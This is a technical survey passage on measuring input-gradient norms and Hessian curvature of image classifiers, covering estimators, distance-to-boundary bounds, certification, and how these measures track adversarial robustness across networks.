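Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue of H by starting from a random unit vector v and repeatedly replacing v with Hv divided by its length. Each multiplication scales the component of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates, and v·Hv approaches that eigenvalue. At the logistic point, one step from (1, 0) gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction of w, and v·Hv = 4.92.

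The speed of power iteration depends on the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues. Suppose the starting vector has equal components along their eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 50, seven steps reduce the second component to below 1% of the first. If they are 100 and 90, this takes 44 steps. Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue of largest absolute value, which may be negative. With eigenvalues of 50 and −100, it returns −100. Adding 100I to H, where I is the identity matrix, shifts these eigenvalues to 150 and 0. Power iteration on H + 100I then returns 150, and subtracting 100 gives 50.

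The Lanczos method uses the same products but keeps every vector instead of only the last. After m steps, it has an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by v, Hv, …, H^(m−1)v. Restricting H to that space gives an m × m matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues approximate those of H. Rounding errors gradually spoil the orthogonality, so careful implementations restore it at each step. In a piecewise-linear network with cross-entropy, K steps are enough in exact arithmetic.

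The products Hv also give the trace of H². Since H is symmetric, ‖Hv‖² = v·H²v, and by the same argument as for the trace, its average is tr(H²) = ‖H‖_F². *Randomized Estimation of T-Eigenvalues of T-SPD Tensors* (2026) points out that one product per vector is enough to estimate both tr(H) and tr(H²). At the logistic point, ‖Hv‖² is 47.4 for (1, 1) and 0.97 for (1, −1). Their mean is 24.2, so ‖H‖_F is 4.92.

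One or two Gaussian vectors are enough for a rough estimate of ‖H‖_F. The bounds in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* imply that, for any matrix, the square root of a one-vector estimate is within a factor of ten of ‖H‖_F with probability at least 92%. With two vectors, the probability is at least 99%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 Gaussian vectors per image to track ‖H‖_F during training.

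### The finite-difference step as a choice of scale

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue for a larger h in the finite-difference product than the smallest that rounding allows, so that it measures how the gradient varies over a larger neighbourhood instead of approximating the true Hv with little compute. The logits of a ReLU network have zero curvature at almost every point, but an attacker moves the image far enough to cross kinks, where J changes from one linear region to the next. A very small h correctly measures the curvature that comes from the cross-entropy loss but misses these changes in J.

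For example, suppose the loss is logistic and the input is one-dimensional. The score is 1 at t = 0 and falls with slope −3 up to t = 0.01 and slope −5 beyond it. The second derivative of the loss at t = 0 is then 0.197 × 9 = 1.77.

| Step h | Change in the loss gradient divided by h |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.77 |
| 0.02 | 30.9 |
| 0.1 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 4.1 |

The smallest step stays within the first region. The step of 0.02 crosses the kink and divides the jump in slope by a small number. Larger steps divide the same jump by larger numbers, and at h = 1 the loss gradient is also close to its maximum of 5. Each value is correct for the neighbourhood its step covers.

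If v is Gaussian, the average of the finite-step estimate v·[∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)]/h exactly equals the trace of H averaged over Gaussian noise around x with standard deviation h. This follows from integration by parts, and the average includes the jumps in slope at kinks. An analyst interested in noise of size σ can therefore set h = σ. In the previous section's hinge-loss example, where the point lies just beyond the kink, differentiating twice gives a trace of 0, while this estimate with h = 0.1 averages about 20.

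Rounding limits how small h can be, because any error in the two gradients gets divided by h. At the logistic point, for a unit vector v along w, the finite step causes an error of about 5.7h, or 0.006 at h = 0.001. If each gradient has a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷, as is plausible in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding adds an error of about 0.0001 at that step, 0.1 at h = 10⁻⁶ and 1 at h = 10⁻⁷, compared with a true value of 4.92. The problem is much worse at lower precision. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between ½ and 1 are 0.0039 apart, so adding 0.001 to a pixel value in that range leaves it unchanged.

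The size of the step is h times the length of v, so h values can't be compared on their own. In their training penalty, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use h = 1.5 with pixels from 0 to 255 and a v of length 1, which moves the image by 0.0059 on the 0–1 scale. Garg and colleagues use h = 0.001 with a v made of ±1 entries, whose length is √3072 ≈ 55 for CIFAR-sized images. This moves the image by 0.055, about nine times as far, although their h is 1,500 times smaller. They don't make clear whether they took the step after dividing the pixels by a standard deviation of about 0.2. If they did, their step is still almost twice as long.

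### Input loss curvature as a memorisation score

Garg and colleagues score each training image by averaging ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖² over ten random sign vectors v and then over the epochs (passes through the training data). Squaring the Hessian prevents the cancellation described earlier and gives large eigenvalues more weight.

The measurements are averaged over epochs because the curvature at the end of training can be misleading. On CIFAR-100, the mean curvature on training images rose until the network began to overfit, then fell. By then the network classified these images correctly, and further training only made it more confident, which flattens the cross-entropy loss. On validation images, the curvature kept rising. A single measurement therefore depends on the epoch and on whether the images come from the training set.

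Garg and colleagues compared their scores with published ones that Feldman and Zhang had obtained by training thousands of networks with and without particular images. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures overstate the agreement because neither score is usually negative, and even unrelated positive scores have a positive cosine similarity (0.5 if both follow exponential distributions). Garg and colleagues also tuned h using the same comparison.

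*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves an upper bound on memorisation, defined as the increase in the probability of classifying an image correctly when that image is in the training set. The bound is the expected input curvature of a network trained without the image, divided by the largest possible loss, plus a constant. One term of that constant is about four times the number of training images multiplied by the network's generalisation error, as a fraction of the largest possible loss. For 50,000 images, this term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible memorisation score, unless the error is below 0.000005. The bound is therefore unlikely to rule out any memorisation score in practice.

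The researchers measured curvature with 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks, grouped the images into 50 bins by memorisation score and found that the highest curvature in each bin rose roughly linearly with memorisation. A maximum per bin doesn't show how well curvature and memorisation agree for individual images. The pattern held for h from 0.001 to 0.1 and for 5, 10 or 20 vectors, but the curvature score itself can change ten-thousandfold over this range of h because it omits the division by h².

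*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between averages and individual images in diffusion models, which generate images from noise. Mean curvature on the training images rose with the share of generated images that were copies, but an image's own curvature didn't predict how often the model copied it.

An image can score high for reasons other than vulnerability to attack. Among the high-scoring images, Garg and colleagues found wrong labels, unusual objects, ambiguous digits and photographs of two objects with a label for only one. When they trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 36 of the 60 highest-scoring CIFAR-100 images belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels. The network can't give identical images different labels, so their high curvature reflects an error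 in the dataset.

Deliberate tampering is another possible cause. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels, so that the network later predicts the chosen class whenever the pattern appears. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) used Lanczos to compute top eigenvectors of the input Hessian for CIFAR networks with such backdoors, and the pattern was often visible in the eigenvectors. The attack worked with fewer altered images than were needed to make the pattern visible, so an ordinary-looking eigenvector doesn't rule out a backdoor.

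### What a report has to include

Reproducing a published gradient norm or trace requires the following details, some of which papers often omit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, for example, give the step for their training penalty but not for their eigenvalue spectra.

| Detail | Why the number depends on it |
|---|---|
| Function, label, and sum or mean over the batch | A mean over 128 images divides the trace by 128 |
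| Network mode and training epoch | Batch statistics mix images, and curvature changes during training |
| Pixel units at the point of differentiation | A 0–255 scale divides the trace by 65,025 |
| Norm of g, and tr H, tr(H²) or ‖H‖_F | Doubling the loss doubles tr H but quadruples tr(H²) |
| Double differentiation, or h and the length of v | The kinked example gives anything from 1.77 to 30.9 |
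| Distribution and number of random vectors, with the standard error | Vectors scaled to length 1 estimate tr H / d instead of tr H |
| Arithmetic precision | Rounding can swamp a small finite difference |
| Number and source of images, and mean, median or percentile | A few steep images can dominate a mean |
| Distribution of predicted probabilities | Confidence alone can bring the cross-entropy trace close to zero |

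## Combining gradient and curvature into one estimate

The gradient norm has units of loss per distance and the curvature has units of loss per distance squared, so they can't be added directly. One way to combine them is to calculate how far the input has to move before the loss reaches a given threshold. Another is to fix a noise level and calculate the typical change in loss. A third is to divide the curvature by the gradient norm.

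### Distance to a loss threshold

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the loss near x with its quadratic approximation and look for the shortest perturbation r* that raises it to a threshold t. Let c = t − L(x) be the rise still needed, ν the top eigenvalue of H, which they assume is positive, and u the unit eigenvector for ν. With ‖·‖ as the Euclidean norm, they prove that

(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1).

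To prove the lower bound, write α for the length of r*. Since r* reaches the threshold, g·r* + ½ r*·Hr* is at least c. The first term is at most ‖g‖α and the second is at most ½να², so

c ≤ ‖g‖α + ½να².

The right-hand side grows with α, so α must be at least the positive value at which the two sides are equal. Solving the quadratic equation for that value gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from one perturbation that works, a step along u in the direction that increases the loss, since the shortest perturbation that works can't be longer than this one.

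For computation, it's better to write the lower bound as

2c / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2νc)).

This form has the same value but doesn't divide by ν, so it remains accurate when the curvature is close to zero, where it approaches the first-order estimate c/‖g‖. When the gradient is close to zero instead, it approaches √(2c/ν).

At the logistic point from the first section, ‖g‖ = 1.34, ν = 4.92 and c = log 2 − 0.313 = 0.380. The gradient alone gives an estimated distance of 0.283, and adding the curvature lowers it to 0.205, close to the true distance of 0.200. The supposed lower bound is still slightly too high because the theorem applies to the quadratic approximation, which keeps the curvature fixed at 4.92. The actual curvature rises along the path to 6.25 at the boundary.

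Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, which is useful only when the curvature term is small. At the logistic point it equals −0.30, so it gives no information. A sharper inequality for the square root reduces the factor of 2 to ½, which raises the bound there to 0.137.

With two classes, t = log 2 marks the decision boundary exactly. With more classes, a loss below log 2 still guarantees a correct prediction, but a prediction can also be correct at a higher loss. The lower bound therefore still estimates a safe distance, but the upper bound no longer estimates the distance to an error.

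### Alignment of the gradient with the top eigenvector

The upper bound is the lower bound with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. The two are equal if the gradient g points along the top eigenvector u. The table holds the logistic point's gradient norm, top eigenvalue and remaining rise fixed, and varies the cosine of the angle between g and u.

| Cosine | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, typical of random vectors | 0.205 | 0.388 |
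| 0.43, ordinary network | 0.205 | 0.293 |
| 0.90, after adversarial fine-tuning | 0.205 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

The cosine of 0.43 is the average for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from the section on the Hessian trace. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained that network for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples, the average rose to 0.90. They describe the bounds as approximately tight. This is fair for the fine-tuned network, which has a gap of 6% in the table, but less so for the ordinary one, which has a gap of 43%.

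A step along the gradient often gives a better upper bound. The curvature in that direction, q = g·Hg/‖g‖², takes one Hessian-vector product to compute, and replacing ν with q in the formula above gives the required step length. If H has a single nonzero eigenvalue and the cosine between g and its eigenvector is 0.43, the upper bound falls from 0.293 to 0.260.

The alignment comes from the structure of cross-entropy on a piecewise-linear network. With two classes, g and u both point along the gradient of the margin, so their cosine is exactly 1. Singla and colleagues prove that the cosine also approaches 1 for confident predictions with many classes. Computing the Hessian products with a finite step, which crosses kinks, may partly explain the lower average in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

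The Hessian of a logit margin has no such structure. Mustafa and colleagues compared the Hessian's operator norm (its largest absolute eigenvalue in the Euclidean case) with the length of the Hessian's product with the gradient. On a network for handwritten digits, the product was typically smaller by about 5, and by much more for some images. They therefore search for the most curved direction instead of assuming that it is the gradient direction.

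### When the trace can replace the top eigenvalue

The distance formula needs the top eigenvalue, but a published measurement may give only the trace. For cross-entropy on a piecewise-linear network with K classes, the trace gives both an upper and a lower bound on the top eigenvalue.

As the section on loss functions showed, H then has rank at most K − 1, meaning at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and none of them is negative. They add up to tr H, so the largest is at least their average and at most their sum:

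tr H/(K − 1) ≤ ν ≤ tr H.

With two classes, the trace equals the top eigenvalue. It can be up to nine times as large with ten classes and up to 999 times as large with 1,000 classes.

The gradient gives another lower limit. Splitting the variance of the logit gradients into a part between the true class and its rivals and a part among the rivals, as in the section on loss functions, gives H as a sum of two matrices without negative eigenvalues. One of them is ggᵀ·p_y/(1 − p_y), so

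ν ≥ ‖g‖² p_y/(1 − p_y).

In the three-class example of that section, the trace is 1.13, so ν is between 0.565 and 1.13 by the rank argument. If the true class is the one with probability 0.7, the squared gradient norm is 0.37 and the lower limit on ν from the gradient is 0.863. The actual value of ν is 0.874.

Using the trace in the distance formula gives a cautious estimate, because a larger curvature gives a shorter distance. In the same example, the distance is 0.403 with the trace and 0.424 with the top eigenvalue. Overestimating ν by a factor of k shortens the distance by at most a factor of √k, so with ten classes the distance from the trace is at least a third of the distance from the top eigenvalue.

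The substitution fails for networks with smooth activation functions, because the logits then have curvature of their own. H can have many more nonzero eigenvalues, some of them negative, so the trace can be smaller than the top eigenvalue. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) point out in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that modern vision transformers use smooth activations instead of ReLU.

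For such networks, the Frobenius norm is a safe replacement for the top eigenvalue. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* instead proposes the root mean square of the weight Hessian's diagonal entries. This prevents diagonal entries of opposite sign from cancelling, but it can still miss curvature. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 50) and (50, 0) has eigenvalues of 50 and −50, but its diagonal entries are both zero.

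### The mean squared change under noise

Under Gaussian noise, the gradient term averages to zero, so the average rise in loss depends only on the trace. Squaring the change before averaging keeps both terms. In the quadratic approximation, noise δ with variance σ² in every entry changes the loss by g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ. The square of this has three parts:

- The squared gradient term has mean σ²‖g‖².
- The cross term (g·δ)(δ·Hδ) changes sign when δ does, so its mean is zero.
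- The squared curvature term is ¼(δ·Hδ)². Since δ·Hδ has mean σ² tr H and variance 2σ⁴ tr(H²), its square has mean σ⁴(2 tr(H²) + (tr H)²).

The mean squared change is therefore

σ²‖g‖² + (σ⁴/4)(2 tr(H²) + (tr H)²).

The random products Hv used to estimate the trace can also be used to estimate tr(H²), so the formula needs no further measurements. Positive and negative eigenvalues don't cancel in it, because tr(H²) is the sum of their squares. The formula counts a fall in loss the same as a rise, so it measures instability rather than harm.

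At the logistic point with σ = 0.1, the gradient part is 0.0181 and the curvature part is 0.0018. Their sum is 0.0199, while the actual mean squared change is 0.0213. Most of the difference comes from the third derivatives. Their product with the gradient term contributes σ⁴ g·∇(tr H), which is of the same order in σ as the curvature part. In this example it is 0.0015, nearly as large as the curvature part. The formula is exact for a quadratic loss, where the third derivatives are zero, but for other losses only the gradient part is reliable as σ becomes small.

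The curvature part overtakes the gradient part when

σ² = 4‖g‖² / (2 tr(H²) + (tr H)²).

In the example this happens at σ = 0.32, where the noise along w is typically larger than the distance to the boundary. At that noise level the formula gives 0.36, and the actual value is 0.40. If H has a single nonzero eigenvalue λ, the crossover is at σ = 1.15‖g‖/λ, so the ratio of curvature to gradient determines the noise level at which the loss is no longer approximately linear.

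### Normalised curvature

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, use this ratio to measure how nonlinear a network is. They define the normalised curvature at x as

𝒞(x) = ‖H‖₂ / (‖g‖₂ + τ),

where ‖H‖₂ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H and τ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies both H and g by 10, so the ratio stays the same apart from the effect of τ. Without this correction, a network with small gradients tends to have a small Hessian too, and one can't tell whether it is more linear or merely flatter.

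The ratio depends on the pixel units, so switching from a 0–1 to a 0–255 scale makes it 255 times smaller. The product of 𝒞 and the length of a perturbation has no units, and to first order it bounds the relative change in the gradient over that perturbation. Multiplying the logits by a constant also changes 𝒞, because the softmax is nonlinear.

On CIFAR-100, the researchers compared an ordinary network with one whose activations and layers they had designed for low curvature, and with an adversarially trained one. These are averages over the test images:

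| Network | ‖g‖₂ | ‖H‖₂ | 𝒞 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 |

The low-curvature and adversarially trained networks have nearly the same normalised curvature 𝒞, but the low-curvature network's gradient is almost three times as large. Normalised curvature therefore can't replace the gradient norm as a measure of sensitivity. The ordinary network used a smooth approximation of ReLU whose second derivative reaches 250 where ReLU has its kink. A sharper or softer approximation could have given different Hessian norms for almost the same classifier.

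Normalised curvature also differed much less between training and test images. In the ordinary network, the test gradients and Hessians were about 13 times as large as the training ones, but 𝒞 differed by only 2.5%. (The printed formula for the relative difference divides by the test value, which can't produce the reported figures of about 12, so the researchers presumably divided by the training value.) Cross-entropy helps explain this. With two classes and a linear score, ‖g‖ is (1 − p)‖w‖ and ‖H‖ is p(1 − p)‖w‖², so 𝒞 is p‖w‖. Greater confidence on training images shrinks the factor 1 − p, but that factor cancels when ‖H‖ is divided by ‖g‖.

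This stability doesn't always hold. For one CIFAR-10 network, *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* reports a top eigenvalue of 2.69 and a gradient norm of 0.05 on training images, and 200.7 and 20.41 on test images. The ratio of the eigenvalue to the gradient norm is therefore about 54 on training images and about 10 on test images. Confident errors could cause this drop because they have large gradients and little curvature.

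𝒞 is unstable when g is close to zero, which can happen in two ways at the logistic point. If its score rises from 1 to 20, ‖g‖ is only 10⁻⁸, and the ratio is 5 without τ but 0.05 with τ = 10⁻⁶. If the score stays at 1 and the loss is squared loss with target 1, g is exactly zero and ‖H‖ is 25, so 𝒞 is 25 million at the same τ and is inversely proportional to τ. A reported average of 𝒞 should therefore come with the value of τ and the share of images whose gradient norm is not much larger than τ.

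### From an approximation to a guarantee

Every estimate so far uses the curvature at x alone. A guarantee needs a limit on the curvature along the whole path, and the operator-norm theorem of Mustafa and colleagues uses such a limit. Let m be the logit margin between the predicted class and one other class. For a budget in the p-norm with dual norm q, let K(R) be the largest value of ‖∇²m‖_{p→q} within distance R of x. This operator norm is the largest q-norm that the margin's Hessian can produce from a vector of p-norm 1. Any perturbation that reduces the margin to zero then has a p-norm of at least

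max over R > 0 of min{ R, m(x) / (‖∇m(x)‖_q + ½R·K(R)) }.

Moving from x to x + δ lowers the margin by at most ‖∇m(x)‖_q‖δ‖_p through the gradient at x, plus at most ½K(R)‖δ‖_p² through curvature if the path stays within distance R of x. Since ‖δ‖_p ≤ R, the total decrease is at most ‖δ‖_p(‖∇m(x)‖_q + ½R·K(R)). Setting this bound equal to m(x) and solving for ‖δ‖_p gives the ratio m(x) / (‖∇m(x)‖_q + ½R·K(R)). With more than two classes, one takes the smallest ratio over the classes other than the predicted one.

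For the margin 1 − t − 10t² from the section on gradient norms, the slope at t = 0 has size 1 and the second derivative has size 20 everywhere. The best R solves R = 1/(1 + 10R), which gives 0.27, the true distance. The first-order theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko, which uses the steepest slope in the ball, guaranteed only 0.2. The new bound is exact here because the curvature is constant and lowers the margin.

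For a max-norm budget, the operator norm is a maximum over all vectors with entries of +1 or −1. For a CIFAR-10 image, there are 2³⁰⁷² such vectors. A simple upper bound is d times the largest absolute eigenvalue, but it can be far too high. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) introduces the same factor of d when it converts its Euclidean curvature term to a max-norm budget.

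The theorem also requires the margins to have second derivatives everywhere, so Mustafa and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth activation in their experiments. Without this condition, the formula can overestimate the distance. In the kinked example of the previous section, the score falls from 1 with slope −3 up to t = 0.01 and slope −5 beyond it. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the formula would give 0.333, while the true distance is 0.204.

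Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, cover kinks by replacing the curvature term with ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation anywhere within a step of size ε. Their loss is the highest other output minus the correct one, so it reaches zero at the boundary. If the loss at x is −m, the prediction is safe up to ε whenever

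(m − ω(ε)) / ‖∇L(x)‖_* ≥ ε.

In the kinked example, ω(ε) is 2ε and the guaranteed distance is 0.200. For real networks, ω could only be estimated from samples, so the distance is a heuristic and is no longer guaranteed.

For smooth networks, an upper bound on the curvature can be proved from the weights. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) calculate such a bound layer by layer in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. If the curvature of the margin m is at most B everywhere and the margin's gradient norm is G, the guaranteed distance is 2m/(G + √(G² + 2Bm)). This is the formula of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with the margin replacing the remaining loss and the proven bound replacing the eigenvalue at x.

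We can use the same limit to prove that an attack succeeds. A step against the margin's gradient must reach the boundary within a distance of 2m/(G + √(G² − 2Bm)), provided G² ≥ 2Bm. For m = 1, G = 5 and B = 10, the true distance to the boundary is between 0.171 and 0.276.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses upper and lower limits on the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian to turn the search for the nearest boundary point into a convex problem. If the solution lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest point. On handwritten digits, the solution was on the boundary in 44% of cases with a two-layer network, 23% with three layers and 20% with four. Singla and Feizi warn that the certificate becomes useless when the eigenvalue limits are much larger than the true eigenvalues.

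Entesari and Fazlyab keep the actual top eigenvalue at x and add a cubic term that limits how quickly the Hessian can change. Their rise in the function over a step r is at most

‖g‖r + ½ max(ν, 0)r² + (M/6)r³,

where M is a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. This turns the quadratic estimate into a guarantee. The cubic term can make the bound worse for long steps, so they also compute bounds that use less information and take the lowest. The table applies these and the other distance estimates to the logistic point, where all the required constants are known.

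| Information used | Distance | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient at x | 0.283 | no |
| Loss gradient and top eigenvalue at x | 0.205 | no |
| Largest loss gradient anywhere, 5 | 0.076 | yes |
| Loss gradient at x and largest 𝒞 anywhere, 5 | 0.128 | yes |
| Loss gradient at x and largest curvature anywhere, 6.25 | 0.195 | yes |
| Loss gradient and top eigenvalue at x, with M = 12.0 | 0.199 | yes |
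| Margin gradient at x and margin curvature, 0 everywhere | 0.200 | yes |

The value of 0.128 comes from a proposition by Srinivas and colleagues that bounds the change in loss using the largest normalised curvature over all inputs.

Opazo derives the limit of 6.25 in a form that also applies to the last layer of a deep network. If D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, no eigenvalue of the cross-entropy Hessian with respect to that layer's input exceeds D²/4. For the logistic point, D is 5, which gives 6.25. On five CIFAR-10 networks, the resulting bound on the rise in loss held in every test, but it became much looser as the perturbation grew. The bound was typically 1.04 times the actual rise for perturbations of 1/100,000 of the layer input's norm, 4.9 times at 1/1,000, and 38 times at 1/100. A guarantee for the image itself also requires a Lipschitz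 constant for all the earlier layers.

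## How well the measures track robustness to attacks

The estimates in the previous section are useful only if networks with small gradients and little curvature withstand attacks better. Researchers test this by computing a measure for several networks, attacking those networks and comparing the results. These comparisons show a large gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. There is much weaker evidence that the measures track robustness among networks trained in the same way, which is the comparison most users need.

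### Attacks as the reference

The usual reference is robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. The third searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that reduce the margin, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by this robust accuracy, with max-norm budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

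A network's measured accuracy under attack is higher when the attack is weaker. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 48.85% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five random restarts and 42.05% under AutoAttack. They also checked whether AutoAttack had converged on an ImageNet network. Doubling the iterations of every attack except Square raised the success rate by 0.02 percentage points. A larger version of AutoAttack raised it by 0.08 points and used more than five times the compute.

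An attack's default settings can affect its success rate more than which named attack is used. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) studied transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on one network and use it against another. Nominally the same attack, computed on a robust ResNet-50, fooled a Swin-B transformer on 68.6% of images with one software library and 42.2% with another, because the libraries differ in step size, number of iterations and preprocessing.

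Robust accuracy at one budget can also give a misleading ranking. Suppose network A's decision boundary is 0.2 away from every image, while network B's is 0.1 away from half the images and 0.5 away from the rest. At a budget of 0.15, A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's is 50%. At a budget of 0.3, A's drops to 0% and B's is still 50%.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's class, so it doesn't require choosing a budget. The size of that perturbation is the image's distance. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that are classified correctly and have a distance greater than ε, so one distance per image gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Each distance can also be compared directly with the same image's margin divided by the margin's gradient norm. The distances are especially useful for ranking ordinary networks,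 because their robust accuracy at the standard budgets is typically zero.

The measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance, and it depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, ran several attacks that use only the predicted class against the same ImageNet network. After 1,000 queries per image, the average Euclidean distance to a chosen wrong class was 89.05 with one attack and 62.78 with another.

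Robustness testing in 2026 is uneven. Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers relies on RobustBench, but Zhang and colleagues tested their Fisher-information score with 20-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack on 500 images. A robust accuracy of 50% on 500 images has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between networks could be sampling noise.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

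The early evidence comes from comparing one ordinary network with one robust one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the input Hessian before and after 20 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, and found that the large ones shrank sharply. This shows that adversarial training reduces curvature, but not that curvature can rank networks by robustness, because the fine-tuning also changed other properties of the network.

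Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a robustness indicator based on both derivatives. To first and second order, a perturbation δ changes the logit margin by at most

Σ|J_i||δ_i| + ½ Σ|λ_i|y_i²,

where J_i are the entries of the margin's gradient, λ_i are the eigenvalues of its Hessian and y_i are the coordinates of δ along the eigenvectors. The prediction is safe, in this approximation, if the sum is smaller than the margin. The indicator is the average size of the gradient entries and the eigenvalues.

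They computed both on 100 images of handwritten digits for two networks with the same structure:

| Network | Accuracy under attack at 0.3 | L1 norm of margin gradient | L1 norm of margin Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | about 500 | 1.26 |
| Adversarially trained | about 88% | about 50 | 0.53 |

Both measures rank the two networks correctly by robustness, but two networks are too few to establish a correlation. The derivation compares the change with the margin, but the indicator leaves the margin out, so some of the drop from 500 to 50 may only reflect smaller logits. The Hessian values are harder to interpret because, if the networks use ReLU units, the margin's Hessian is zero at almost every input, and nonzero values probably result from the method of calculation.

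Later work used larger networks and stronger attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the L1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images for six published networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 | Mean ‖g‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.35% | 0% | 3,013 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 84.84% | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-L, ordinary | 86.13% | 0% | 2,408 |
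| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 63.99% | 34.96% | 56.8 |
| Swin-B, adversarially trained | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.4 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.7 |

For each architecture, the gradient norm of the ordinary network is between 53 and 104 times that of the robust one. Curvature differs even more. On 3,200 images, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the input Hessian averaged about a million for an ordinary Swin-B and 0.75 for an adversarially trained one. The normalised curvature averaged about 10,000 for the ordinary network and 2.17 for the adversarially trained one. Gaps this large are hard to attribute to logit scale or choice of loss, so the measures separate the two kinds of network.

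### Why pooling inflates the correlation

Across the six networks in the table, the correlation between gradient norm and AutoAttack accuracy is −0.92, but almost all of it comes from the gap between the three adversarially trained networks and the other three. If we reverse the order of the gradient norms among the adversarially trained networks, so that the least robust gets the smallest norm, the correlation is still −0.92. It therefore doesn't show whether the gradient norm ranks the networks correctly within either group.

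The same problem affects measures of how much the gradient changes around an image. Jiang and Chen compute the gradient at the image and at five randomly perturbed copies, with each pixel value moved by at most 1/255. They then average the cosine of the angle between the original gradient and each of the others, and call this average local gradient consistency. It is 1 if the gradient's direction doesn't change, and multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't affect it.

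On 200 ImageNet images, eight ordinary networks had consistencies from 0.36 to 0.90, and three adversarially trained ones had consistencies from 0.98 to 1.00. The differences among the ordinary networks don't obviously correspond to robustness. The ordinary Swin-B had a consistency of 0.36 and the ordinary ResNet-50 had 0.64, yet Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured zero accuracy under AutoAttack for both architectures.

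Jiang and Chen used the measure to predict whether randomly resizing the image during a transfer attack helps the attacker, not to predict robust accuracy. They describe the correlation they found as a separation between two groups rather than a graded relation. They acknowledge that they did not show that their measure works better than looking up how the network was trained. Any measure that only separates ordinary from adversarially trained networks has the same limitation, since the training record usually shows which kind a network is. On CIFAR-10, their threshold wrongly classed two of the four ordinary networks as robust.

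### Networks trained in the same way

*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) is an early comparison of networks that were all trained without adversarial training. The researchers trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with eight batch sizes, from 16 to 2,048 images. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.8% and 79.3%, but accuracy under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.01 fell from 42.7% for the smallest batch to 16.3% for the largest.

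The input derivatives didn't explain the fall. Here are three of the eight networks, with all values from test images:

| Batch size | ‖g‖ | Top eigenvalue of the input Hessian | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.55 | 234.5 | 43.3% |
| 512 | 10.42 | 100.0 | 25.1% |
| 2,048 | 18.08 | 240.2 | 16.3% |

The network with a batch size of 512 had less than half the gradient norm and top eigenvalue of the network with a batch size of 32, yet it was much less robust. Across all 28 pairs of networks, the one with the smaller gradient norm had the higher accuracy under attack in only 7. The one with the smaller top eigenvalue had the higher accuracy in 13, about what we would expect by chance.

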